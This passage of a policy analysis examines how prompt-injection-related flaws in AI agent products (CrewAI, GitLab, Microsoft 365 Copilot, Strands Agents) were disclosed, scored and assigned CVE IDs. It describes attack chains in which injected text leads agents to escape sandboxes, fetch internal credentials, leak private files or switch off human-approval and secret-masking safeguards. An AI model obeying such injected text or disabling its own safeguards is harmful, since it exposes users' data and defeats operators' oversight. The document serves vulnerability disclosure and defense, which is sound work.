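
### What the May revision changed

CERT/CC's machine-readable file from 30 March lists CrewAI as affected by the two sandbox flaws and gives no status for the other two flaws, on which the company had not commented. The 20 May revision lists CrewAI as affected by all four and includes a new statement from the company.

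By then CrewAI had removed the Code Interpreter and its sandbox. It deprecated the setting that allowed code execution and told users to run code in external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona. For the other two flaws, it added central checks on paths and addresses, which it enforces in the RAG tool and more than 20 others. The address checks block private and internal addresses, including the metadata service from which a cloud machine gets its credentials. Operators can set a variable to allow unsafe paths again. According to the statement, all the issues are fixed in current releases.

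CERT/CC did not update its own text to match. The overview still says that the vendor has addressed only some of the flaws. The solution section still says that no complete patch exists, lists CrewAI's March plans as future work, and advises users to restrict a tool that current versions no longer contain. Readers will learn that an update is available only if they reach the vendor section.

CrewAI's statement doesn't give a version number either, but the company's changelog does. CrewAI removed the Code Interpreter in the preview version 1.14.0a4, and 1.14.0 also has the path and address checks. An earlier preview, 1.11.0rc1, fixed a "code interpreter sandbox escape issue", which was probably the ctypes problem. The security firm Snyk named a fix before CERT/CC did. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting crewai-tools package* (2026), dated 7 April, recommends 1.14.0a4 for CVE-2026-2287.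 That was eight days after CERT/CC published its note and 43 days before it revised the note.

The CVE records are no better. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) lists 1.0 as the only affected version and gives no fixed version, and the other three records do the same. A scanner that matched only the listed version would not flag version 1.13, which still lacked the path and address checks. The records also name the product as CrewAI, but Snyk traces CVE-2026-2287 to crewai-tools, a separate package. The CVE record for one of the SGLang flaws was more up to date than CERT/CC's note, but for CrewAI an operator has to read the changelog.

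### Splitting the CrewAI report

A coordinator can split a mixed report by listing the steps of the attack and asking who can change what at each one. A step gets an identifier if it has a discrete fix. The coordinator records anything without such a fix as a remaining problem. The result for CrewAI follows.

| Step | Who can change it | What they can change | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker's text reaches the agent, in a chat message or in something it reads | The operator | Who may talk to the agent, and which sources it reads | None |
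| 2. The model follows the text as an instruction | The model's developer | Further training, which may make this rarer | None |
| 3. The agent calls a tool with input the attacker chose | The developer who built the agent | Which tools it has, and which calls need a person's approval | None |
| 4a. The Code Interpreter cannot reach Docker and carries on | CrewAI | Refuse to run | CVE-2026-2287 |
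| 4b. The sandbox lets the code call C functions | CrewAI | Block the modules, or remove the sandbox | CVE-2026-2275 |
| 4c. A search tool fetches an internal address | CrewAI | Check the address | CVE-2026-2286 |
| 4d. The JSON loader opens a file it should not | CrewAI | Check the path | CVE-2026-2285 |
| 5. The attacker uses stolen credentials, or control of the machine | The operator | What the machine and its credentials can reach | None |

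Steps 4a and 4b go together. Steps 4c and 4d are separate routes, and an attacker may need only one of them.

A fix is discrete if the vendor can ship it in a numbered version and an outsider can confirm that it is there. Fixes for all four of CrewAI's flaws meet this definition, because an analyst can test each tool on its own, without a model. Step 2 doesn't meet it, and people disagree about whether prompt injection can ever be fixed in this sense. Step 3 is borderline. Giving an agent a code interpreter is the developer's decision, so it doesn't normally warrant an ID, but if a framework enabled code execution by default, its vendor could fix that default.

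Considerable risks remain in CrewAI 1.14.0. An agent built on it still runs a model that may follow injected text, and an attacker can still steer its tools within their permitted uses. The new address check blocks internal addresses, but the search tools must still be able to fetch public pages. Code now runs in another company's sandbox, which also receives any data the agent sends there, and that company would be responsible for any hole in the sandbox.

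CERT/CC made about half of this split. It gave each software flaw its own ID and kept all four in one note, which seems right because they share a finder, a vendor and an attack route. The note identifies prompt injection as that route and advises users to limit untrusted input, but it has no entry for the model's part. A short paragraph would be enough to explain that the model will still obey injected text after the update, and to say who can reduce the risk. It could also list the models the finder used and how often the attack worked, which CERT/CC did not report for either framework. Without such an entry, a reader could easily take CrewAI's assurance that all issues are fixed to cover prompt injection as well.

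### Triage of the parts and of the whole

CERT/CC's triage table leads to different decisions for the individual flaws and for the report as a whole. All four flaws were credible and concerned one supplier. There is no public record of whether Porat wrote to CrewAI before CERT/CC did. If he hadn't, the table's result would be to decline everything, so this section assumes that he had. The utility rating depends partly on whether attackers can automate the exploit, which CISA judged they can for three of the flaws but not for CVE-2026-2275. It also depends on whether the agent runs on one person's computer or on a server with many people's data.

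| Triaged item | Utility | Outcome if CrewAI counts as active | Outcome if CrewAI counts as unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | Laborious or efficient | Track at most | Track if laborious with minimal safety impact, otherwise coordinate |
| CVE-2026-2287 | Efficient or super effective | Track at most | Coordinate |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Efficient or super effective | Track at most | Coordinate |
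| CVE-2026-2285 | Efficient or super effective | Track at most | Coordinate |
| The whole report | Efficient or super effective | Track at most | Coordinate |

By March, CrewAI had responded about two of the four flaws but not the other two. If CERT/CC triaged the flaws separately, it would give the two sandbox flaws no more than "track" and would coordinate the address and file flaws. It would then publish the file flaw, which CISA considers the least severe of the four, but not the sandbox flaws. If CERT/CC triaged all four together, it would need a single value for engagement. That value would probably be "active", because CrewAI did take part, and CERT/CC would then publish nothing. CERT/CC actually published all four together, which was better than either result.

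Rating the flaws separately can also make the whole report look less serious. If CrewAI had been silent and the agent ran on a developer's own computer, CVE-2026-2275 alone would be rated "laborious", and with minimal safety impact the outcome would be "track". The whole report would be rated at least "efficient", because the attacker can choose a route that a script can repeat, and the outcome would become "coordinate". The safety impact can also be higher for the whole report. Reading one file may do negligible harm, but the harm from controlling a machine is harder to call negligible if, say, a clinic uses it to book appointments.

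The same thing happens with CVSS. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2285* (2026) gives the file flaw 7.5, since it harms only confidentiality. The exploitability is the familiar 3.887 and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595, which add up to 7.482. But CERT/CC warns that attackers could use this flaw to steal credentials. If the file contains a password with which the attacker can log in and run commands, the harm no longer stops at reading. The CVSS 3.1 user guide lets analysts score such a chain as one attack, with the exploitability of the first flaw and the impact of the last:

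3.887 + 5.873 = 9.760

This rounds up to 9.8. An operator who sorts repairs by the published score would not know that a flaw rated "high" has become part of a "critical" attack. The 9.8 describes the worst case, since many files contain nothing so useful.

CISA's other scores make this harder to see because it seems to have counted later steps in some of them. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2286* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 for the address flaw, with high impact on integrity and availability, although the description mentions only acquiring content. Scored like the file flaw, it would get 7.5. CISA also gave the two sandbox flaws different vectors, although they have nearly the same result. It decided that CVE-2026-2275 requires a user's action and affects more than the vulnerable component, and scored it 9.6. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) shows that CISA decided the opposite on both points for that flaw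 and scored it 9.8.

All of these scores use a low attack complexity, which assumes that the model follows the injected instructions. If an analyst rated the complexity high because models sometimes refuse, the chain's exploitability would fall to 2.221 and its score to 8.1. Whether that rating is reasonable depends on the model and how often the attack succeeds against it, and neither is on record.

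### How national CSIRTs passed the cases on

ThaiCERT, Thailand's national team, published an advisory on CrewAI on 2 April, three days after CERT/CC. ThaiCERT's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in CrewAI Allow Sandbox Escape and Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains all four flaws, how an attacker can combine them, and the role of direct and indirect prompt injection. It also repeats the advice to users. It cites SecurityWeek's article instead of CERT/CC's note, and its wording is less cautious than CERT/CC's. CERT/CC had reported that CrewAI planned to "evaluate" changes that would stop the fallback. SecurityWeek wrote that the maintainers were working on them, and ThaiCERT that they were "actively working" on them. This did no harm, since CrewAI eventually removed the whole tool, but an operator in early April could have expected more than the company had promised.

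Spain's INCIBE has a separate page for each flaw, and *CVE-2026-2286* (2026), *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) and *CVE-2026-2285* (2026) each repeat the short CVE description and the score. None of the descriptions mentions prompt injection or the other flaws, so a reader of the file-flaw page sees a score of 7.5 but not what the flaw could lead to. The pages also repeat the mistake about versions, listing only 1.0.0 as vulnerable. INCIBE last modified them on 15 April, after Snyk had named a fixed version.

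The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) has the most detailed record of the MS-Agent flaw. Its *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) has the same text and version range as the CVE record. NCSC-NL created it 29 minutes after the CVE record appeared and had revised it 27 times by 24 March, often only to update a score. This speed suggests a largely automatic process, and the results are mixed. NCSC-NL scores the flaw 4.5 and lists the fact that attackers can exploit it over a network as a reason for *lowering* the score, which is hard to understand. However, the record includes seven entries for Red Hat's AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI, which Red Hat says contain the MS-Agent component. CERT/CC listed only ModelScope, with the status "Unknown", so a Red Hat customer would learn more from the Dutch record. The record omits CERT/CC's advice on sandboxes and allowlists, which readers have to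 follow a link to find.

Two other teams passed on little more than the CVE text. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), from Croatia, repeats the description and CISA's score of 6.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) does the same, with the description in English and marked as awaiting translation.

CERT/CC included "crafted prompt-derived input" in the CVE description for MS-Agent, so even short entries that copy it show that the attack starts with a prompt. None of the four CrewAI descriptions mention prompts, so teams that copied the CVE text instead of reading the note missed the connection to prompt injection. CERT/CC could have prevented this by adding a few words to each description to name prompt injection and the related CVE IDs.

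## GitLab and Microsoft 365 Copilot: prompt injections that received CVE IDs

In the MS-Agent and CrewAI cases, CERT/CC blamed the software that acted on the model's output. GitLab and Microsoft have each assigned a CVE ID to a flaw that they describe as prompt injection or something close to it. GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 (February 2025) covers a flaw that could let an attacker read a private entry on its platform, where companies store code and track work. Microsoft's CVE-2025-32711 (June 2025), better known as EchoLeak, covers a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files.

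The finder of the GitLab flaw reported it directly to the company through its bug bounty programme on HackerOne, according to Wiz's *CVE-2024-3303*, and the security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak directly to Microsoft. Under its triage table, CERT/CC would have declined or at most tracked either report, because each concerned a single supplier that was responding.

| | GitLab | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
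|---|---|---|
| Who assigned the ID | GitLab | Microsoft |
| Reserved | 4 April 2024 | 9 April 2025 |
| Published | 13 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| Score | 6.4, medium | 9.3, critical |
| Weakness type | CWE-1427, prompt injection | CWE-74, injection in general |
| What the vendor changed | New releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | Its own hosted service, in May 2025 |
| What customers had to do | Upgrade any copy they ran themselves | Nothing |

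### The private issue in GitLab

A GitLab issue is an entry for a bug or task, with a discussion attached. Only certain members can read private issues. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), the official record, describes a flaw in GitLab's Enterprise Edition that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue's contents.

Readers have to infer the attack path from the CVSS vector in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025). The vector describes a complex attack over the network that requires an ordinary account and some action by another user. Most likely, the attacker leaves text where an AI feature will read it, and a colleague with wider access then uses that feature. The model has the colleague's permissions, so the injected text can make it copy a private issue to a place the attacker can see.

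These conditions make the exploitability low:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 1.182

The impact is

6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.177

and the sum of 6.359 rounds up to 6.4. GitLab rated the harm to integrity as high, although its description mentions only reading. Without that rating the score would be 4.8.

GitLab published the ID 315 days after reserving it. The record lists exact version numbers but doesn't describe what GitLab changed. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303 (GCVE-0-2024-3303)* (2025) marks GitLab's page on the flaw as requiring permission to view. NVD's analysts entered "noinfo" as the weakness type in August 2025, according to yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303*, a mirror of the data.

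### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

The EchoLeak attacker needed only to send the victim an email. Copilot gathers related material before its model answers a question, and that material could include the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. The model then followed instructions in the email, and private data left the company without anyone clicking a link. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* lists chat logs, OneDrive files, SharePoint content and Teams messages among the data an attacker could reach.

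The model following injected instructions was only one part of the attack chain. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) also mentions weak isolation between trusted and untrusted content, tools that ran automatically, and a way around the content security policy (a browser's rules on which outside sites a page may contact). Microsoft gave the whole chain one CVE ID, whereas CERT/CC gave each of CrewAI's software flaws its own. Microsoft's record doesn't show which weaknesses in the Copilot chain the company fixed.

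Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's one-line description, "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot", and its vector. Microsoft rated the flaw as easy to exploit, with no account and no user interaction, and decided that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component. The exploitability is the familiar 3.887 and the impact is about 4.717, so the score is

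1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) ≈ 9.293

or 9.3 after rounding. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a different assessment of 7.5, in which the scope does not change and integrity is unharmed.

The user interaction value is debatable in both cases. According to a social media post on Intruder's page, the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. If an analyst counted that question as interaction, as GitLab may have done for the use of its own AI feature, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2. The attack is accurately called "zero-click" because the victim never touches the email, but an employee probably still had to use Copilot.

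TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the flaw and customers needed to do nothing. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that there was no evidence of malicious use. The CVE record has a dash in place of a version number, and GCVE shows that Microsoft tagged the product as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft could have used dates to identify the affected service but didn't, so the record gave customers no starting date for searching their old mail for an attack.

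### CWE-1427 and where assigners place the fault

GitLab could give its flaw a precise label because MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, had just added a type for it. MITRE added CWE-1427 on 19 November 2024, after GitLab's ID was reserved but before it was published. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian had proposed the new type in June.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. This definition places the flaw in how the product constructs the prompt, which makes the application's developer responsible even though the model makes the error. However, MITRE also mentions training as one stage at which the weakness can arise.

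MITRE advises assigners that they might need a type other than CWE-1427 for jailbreaks, or for prompts that include untrusted material from third parties, as in indirect prompt injection, but it does not name one. EchoLeak is an indirect injection, and the GitLab flaw probably is too. Microsoft used the older labels for EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it under CWE-77, command injection, while Microsoft's record, last updated in February 2026, lists it under CWE-74, a broader category.

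Use of CWE-1427 is growing from a small base. A mirror site's *CWE-1427* page listed seven CVE records in May 2026. GCVE's page listed 19 in mid-October, and CIRCL's listed 29 in mid-November. vuln.today's listed only 17 that month, so the total depends on the database. All of these totals are small compared with the 8,311 records that one assigner, the security firm VulnCheck, published in 180 days.

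Among 21 of these records, dated from February 2025 to November 2026, not one names a model as the affected product. The products are coding agents, libraries of tools, chat applications and business platforms. The vendors themselves assigned 11 of the IDs, including four from Salesforce and three each from GitLab and Amazon, and 15 of the 21 records name a fixed version. The descriptions also tend to blame something other than the model:

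- VulnCheck's record for Vibe-Trading, a trading agent, blames tools that ran the model's commands as root, with no list of permitted commands and no approval step.
- In Vikunja, a task manager, the software copied project titles unchanged into the instructions for a coding agent.
- Lavish, an editor, had a local server with no login, through which any website the user visited could queue text for an agent. GitHub gave this flaw three other weakness types besides CWE-1427.

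Assigners therefore mostly treat prompt injection as a defect in an application, which can be fixed and given a CVE ID. Only Tenable, in its record on the coding tool Windsurf, named the model on which the attack worked. Omitting the model's name makes sense if the application is at fault, but an operator who later changes the model can't tell whether the risk has changed.

INCIBE, the Spanish institute, came closest to giving an ID to model behaviour. Its CVE-2026-4399 covers Millie, a customer chatbot from the company 1millionbot, which users could lead into giving restricted answers or doing unrelated tasks at the company's expense. INCIBE writes that attackers could evade safeguards instilled during the model's training, which describes a jailbreak. It scored the flaw 8.7 on CVSS 4.0, based on a high loss of confidentiality that the description barely supports. CERT/CC gave Time Bandit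 neither an ID nor a score. The Millie record also lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed, so operators running that version can't tell from the record whether they are vulnerable.

In one record, Johnson Controls almost certainly used CWE-1427 by mistake. The flaw lets an attacker make an installer load the wrong file, and it has no apparent connection with a language model.

### The UK argument that prompt injection is not SQL injection

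MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection and rates the effectiveness of cleaning the input as "High". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued against this way of thinking on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, warned that comparing prompt injection with older injection flaws is dangerous because it suggests that the older remedies will work.

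Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a query, the visitor can add commands, and the database will run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This works because databases already distinguish instructions from data, and the programmer only has to use that distinction.

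A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from a single sequence, which can contain both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark some of the text as data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods add the distinction to a system that lacks it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

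He proposes a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because this fix isn't available inside the model. Developers should therefore use safeguards in ordinary code to limit what the system can do after someone has confused it. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may need to do without a language model for that purpose.

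One simple rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Aim Labs made nearly the same point about EchoLeak, objecting that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Applied strictly, the rule would have prevented the leak, because Copilot would have had no access to company files while it read an outsider's email. But Copilot also couldn't have answered a question that needs both a customer's email and the company's contract with that customer, and answering such questions is much of the reason for buying an assistant like Copilot.

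The argument about the model is strong but not a proof. David C writes in some places that the risk can't be mitigated, but elsewhere he is more cautious ("a good chance"). His case also rests on how current models work, and someone could in principle build a model that handles instructions and data separately. The argument also leaves room for complete fixes to particular products, since a tool that can't send data outside the company won't do so even if an email confuses the model. He cites research at Google and ETH Zurich on designs of this kind. MITRE's example of a good repair similarly rejects any input that is not a correctly formed CWE number. But this works only where the legitimate input has a narrow format, so nobody can write such a check for an email.

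### What "fixed" can mean

A vendor can stop an attack like EchoLeak at several points, and calling the flaw "fixed" is a much stronger claim at some of those points than at others.

| Where the vendor intervenes | What the change does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Blocks known forms of the attack | Other wordings |
| Further training of the model | Makes it obey injected text less often | Some chance of success on each attempt |
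| Selection of material | Keeps outsiders' text away from private files | Injection by insiders, and through sources wrongly trusted |
| Route by which data leaves | Closes that route for any wording | Other routes, and wrong or manipulated answers |

Suppose further training cut an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%. An attacker who sent the email to 100 employees would still have a good chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent:

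1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Closing the route works the same way on every email, and an engineer can test it without a model, as with CrewAI's fixes. Microsoft's phrase "fully mitigated" could refer to either kind of change. If Microsoft closed the route, the phrase is reasonable for the attack that Aim Labs reported, but it doesn't mean that Copilot has stopped obeying injected text.

Later records are consistent with that reading. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another information disclosure flaw in Copilot, published in October 2025 with the same vector and 9.3 score as EchoLeak. STAR Labs (2026) covers a further Copilot disclosure flaw, from March 2026, and lists updates to client programs such as Word for iOS, so some customers did have an update to install. Neither entry gives enough detail to show whether these flaws shared a cause with EchoLeak.

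In July 2026 GitLab published CVE-2026-15077, a flaw in its AI code review that could expose information from projects the attacker had no right to see. In October it published CVE-2026-96893, which let a user insert text into an agent's instructions and have commands run under other people's names. GitLab's own staff found both flaws, which first appeared in version 19.1, long after the fix for the 2024 flaw. They arose because GitLab had added new features that passed untrusted text to a model, not because the earlier fix had failed. Each new feature needed its own protection.

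Amazon had a similar experience within one product, Strands Agents Tools, a library that gives agents functions to call:

- On 3 August 2026 Amazon disclosed that an injected prompt could switch off the step in which a person approves shell commands. It named 0.8.0 as the fixed version.
- On 25 August it disclosed a way around the approval step for Python code, fixed in 0.8.5.
- On 28 October it disclosed that a prompt could turn off the masking of passwords and keys, fixed in 0.8.6. It also told users to replace any credentials that had been exposed to the tool.

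In all three cases, the model could control a safeguard meant to limit it. Removing that control is a real fix, because no prompt can then restore it. But after three CVE IDs in three months, it seems it would have been better to look for every safeguard the model could switch off than to wait for the next report.

"Fixed" in a prompt injection record is therefore best read as meaning that one path through one product has been closed. Operators can check GitLab's version number to confirm that the change is installed, while Microsoft's customers have to take the company's word for it. Like CERT/CC's note on CrewAI, both records would be more useful if they listed the weaknesses that remain after the fix. Operators would then know to keep restricting what the assistant can read and to watch for failed tool calls, which David C recommends monitoring as an early sign that an attacker is refining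 an attempt.

### Counting the incidents that did and did not get an ID

The available counts don't show how often prompt injections and similar flaws receive a CVE ID, because the CWE-1427 totals include only flaws that received one. Those totals also omit EchoLeak and MS-Agent, whose assigners chose other weakness types, and include the Johnson Controls installer.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes regular round-ups of AI incidents, but they don't offer a better count because they include incidents that aren't product flaws. In the list for the second quarter of 2025 (OWASP, 2025), only one of the first six titles contains a CVE ID, and it is for an ordinary software bug in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. The other five include a voice scam against banks, a data breach at DeepSeek and Sony Music's action against deepfake songs. A scam phone call has no product for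 a vendor to repair, so its lack of an ID isn't evidence of how the CVE system treats model behaviour.

The 2026 round-ups are also selections. OWASP describes its first-quarter report as not exhaustive and its second-quarter report as "six selected cases". The choice of dates can also affect the proportion of incidents with CVE IDs. OWASP (2026) ended its first-quarter coverage on 11 April, and Claw Times (2026), a news site on AI agents, names three CVE IDs in agent software that became public in the days after 14 April. In a list of only a few incidents, adding those three would change the proportion considerably.

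A sound count would need a complete set of reports, chosen before anyone knew which would get CVE IDs. It would be enough to take all the valid prompt injection reports that one vendor's bounty programme received in a year and sort them by whether the attack exposed data, ran commands or only produced unwanted text. GitLab and Microsoft have the records to produce one.

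## NVIDIA's proposal to give CVE IDs to software and not to models

GitLab and Microsoft each attached a CVE ID to a product and named no model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post from September 2025, argues that this practice should be a rule. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it releases its own models and writes frameworks and inference servers, such as TensorRT-LLM. Under the rule, its software could still receive CVE IDs, but its models almost never would.

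### Two questions before a model gets an ID

According to NVIDIA, when people propose a CVE ID for a model, the problem is usually one of three others. It may be a bug in the surrounding software, in which case the software should get the ID. It may be tampering with the weights or training data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply chain security (checks on where files came from and whether anyone has altered them). Or it may be a statistical property of models in general, such as memorising some training data, which the application's designer has to allow for.

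NVIDIA would ask two questions before assigning an ID to a model:

1. Has the model failed at inference, its intended function of computing outputs from inputs, in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the issue specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases, and goes through the known attacks to show why.

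| Attack | What the attacker does | Where NVIDIA sees the fault | ID for the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copies a model's weights or behaviour by querying it | The application allows unrestricted queries or returns too much detail | No |
| Leakage of training data | Learns whether a record was in the training data, or gets the model to repeat it | The system lacks privacy protections or query monitoring | No |
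| Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks | Crafts an input that the model misclassifies, or that gets a forbidden answer | The application does not detect or limit such inputs | No |
| Malicious code in a model file | Hides code that runs when a program loads or uses the file | The file format or the framework | No |
| Poisoned training data | Plants a backdoor, so that a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | The weights themselves | Possibly |

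The proposal's treatment of malicious code is the easiest part to accept, as the SGLang cases show. NVIDIA gives Lambda layers as an example of a framework flaw, which puts it on CERT/CC's side in the Keras dispute, where Google denied any vulnerability.

An early case supports NVIDIA's view of extraction. Attackers could build a copy of the model in Proofpoint's email security product from the scores the product gave out. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recounts that this flaw got an ID, CVE-2019-20634, and that the remedy was to limit the information the product gave out, which did not require changing the model.

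NVIDIA's reasoning is weaker on leaked training data. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can reproduce patients' records, a hospital using the model can filter its own chatbot's answers, but anyone else can download the weights and extract the records without a filter. The company would have to withdraw the weights and train new ones. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy as a protection for the system around the model, but developers usually apply it to the model itself, adding noise during training to limit how much the weights retain about any one record.

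The answer to the first question also depends on what counts as the model's function. If the function is only to turn inputs into outputs according to the weights, a model can hardly ever fail. But developers train models to refuse some requests and advertise these refusals, so refusing is arguably part of the intended function. NVIDIA does not explain who decides what the intended function is.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents piece by piece through an insecure website. The database works as designed, so the website is at fault. The UK's NCSC objects to such comparisons because a website's developer can fully fix SQL injection, whereas an application's developer cannot fully fix attacks on the model. NVIDIA could still be right that the application's developer should act first, since an application can limit the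 damage a manipulated model does. But its rule assigns the whole fault to that developer, who can repair only part of it.

The exception for backdoors shows the same difficulty. NVIDIA would consider an ID for a backdoor because the poisoned weights are a discrete artifact that people can track, although it thinks supply chain checks are often the better tool. A model that recites patients' records is just as discrete an artifact. The difference is that someone planted the backdoor on purpose, which neither of NVIDIA's questions covers.

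### What an ID on a model could achieve

Five years earlier, four researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute had considered the opposite policy. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. They wanted to connect machine-learning researchers with security teams, because the two groups seldom spoke. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, generally without warning people who used the affected methods. Security teams organised their work around CVE IDs. US civilian agencies, for example, usually read an order to patch "known" vulnerabilities as meaning those in the NVD, which requires an ID for every entry. An ID would give both groups a common name for a problem and help researchers learn some of the language of operational security.

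The first thought experiment gave a CVE ID to VU#425163, the CERT/CC note on adversarial examples, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to write. They concluded that the CNA rules of the time called for one. Those rules gave a single ID to a specification that nobody could implement securely, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent. It is a good reply to NVIDIA's second question, because the weakness is shared by every product that uses MD5 and people can still learn from the entry what to avoid. But users of classifiers, unlike users of MD5, had no stronger alternative to switch to.

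Scoring the flaw produced an odd result. Spring and colleagues assumed an easy attack over the network, a changed scope (because a fooled classifier can steer a car), high harm to integrity and availability, and none to confidentiality. The combined harm is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.806, which the CVSS 3.1 formula turns into an impact of

7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 5.76

Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 and multiplying by 1.08 gives about 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0. A classifier that sorts holiday photos would also score 10.0, because an algorithm has no particular use on which to base a "reasonable worst case". The researchers suspected that CVSS was the wrong tool.

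Many of CERT/CC's analysts preferred a CWE entry, which would not attribute the flaw to any particular product. They pointed out that nobody owns gradient descent and that not every system built with it takes input from attackers. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, so an ID for a flaw with no fix could leave them in breach of their own policy indefinitely. This is a better argument for NVIDIA's position than the one about noise.

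MITRE has since taken that route for prompt injection, with CWE-1427. According to the history on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, the first material for that entry dates to March 2023, 20 months before MITRE published it. A weakness type gives researchers and operators a shared term, but it doesn't identify which products are affected. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller, a product manager at the security firm Zafran, blames the lack of a common identifier for inconsistent reports and uneven repairs.

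The second thought experiment gave IDs to particular trained models. The example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. A record about those detectors could advise sites to require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a deceptive heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. NVIDIA's claim that IDs on models give no actionable guidance is therefore too strong. However, someone would have to track every retrained variant of each detector, and researchers might stop releasing models if an ID seemed to discredit a model.

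Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, but they found a CVE ID that may already fit the second experiment. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, and NVIDIA could reply that the ID belongs to Apple's software. But if Apple's description is accurate, a vendor can repair a security flaw by improving a model, which weakens the claim that such repairs happen only in the code around the model.

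The security company Palo Alto Networks is more concerned with the case that NVIDIA treats as an exception. Its paper *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) calls for a catalogue that covers backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The paper argues that these fall outside the CVE Program because the programme has focused on vulnerabilities and excluded malicious components. It recommends extending the CVE Program and other trusted channels instead of building new ones, and it supports a White House plan for an AI-ISAC, a centre where US critical infrastructure sectors would share threat information.

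If Palo Alto Networks is right about the programme's scope, NVIDIA's exception would require a change in CVE practice that NVIDIA does not mention. A record of a backdoored model would at least be useful because an operator who found the model in a product could remove it. Palo Alto Networks does not explain what operators should do about a poisoned dataset when they can't tell which models were trained on it.

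### A separate process for flaws

Many complaints about models don't involve a security breach. A hiring model may be biased, or a spam filter may miss too much spam. Cattell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face and the AI Village, a community of security researchers, propose a separate system for these complaints, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design.

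The vendor would write the intent and scope into a model card, a public document about the model. The intent includes measurable promises, for example that a malware detector will miss at most 10% of malicious files on each customer's data. The scope lists the known problems that the vendor does not expect to fix within a year.

Under this definition, one missed file is not a flaw, because the vendor has already admitted that the detector makes mistakes. But if a customer tests 100 malicious files and the detector misses 20, the customer has good evidence that it misses more than the vendor promised, because a true miss rate of 10% would produce a result this bad only about 0.2% of the time. The vendor could object that the customer chose unusually difficult files, and Cattell and colleagues expect such disputes. The submitter can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask for the vendor's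 confidential data and judge the claim without publishing the data. The vendor would keep accepted examples and rerun them periodically, since a later version of the model can bring back an old flaw. CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks report no such retests.

An obvious weakness of the proposal is that vendors write the model cards. A vendor could declare that its model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope, and most reports would then fail. Cattell and colleagues answer with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people rely on it, whatever the card says. They do not set the threshold, and they concede that model cards have no agreed standard. They planned a first trial at the DEF CON security conference in 2024.

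Flaw disclosure could operate alongside NVIDIA's rule. NVIDIA explains where CVE IDs don't belong but doesn't say where users can report the behaviour it excludes. Flaw disclosure would give them a place to do that, and they could report Time Bandit there without anyone having to settle whether a ban on weapons advice is a security policy.

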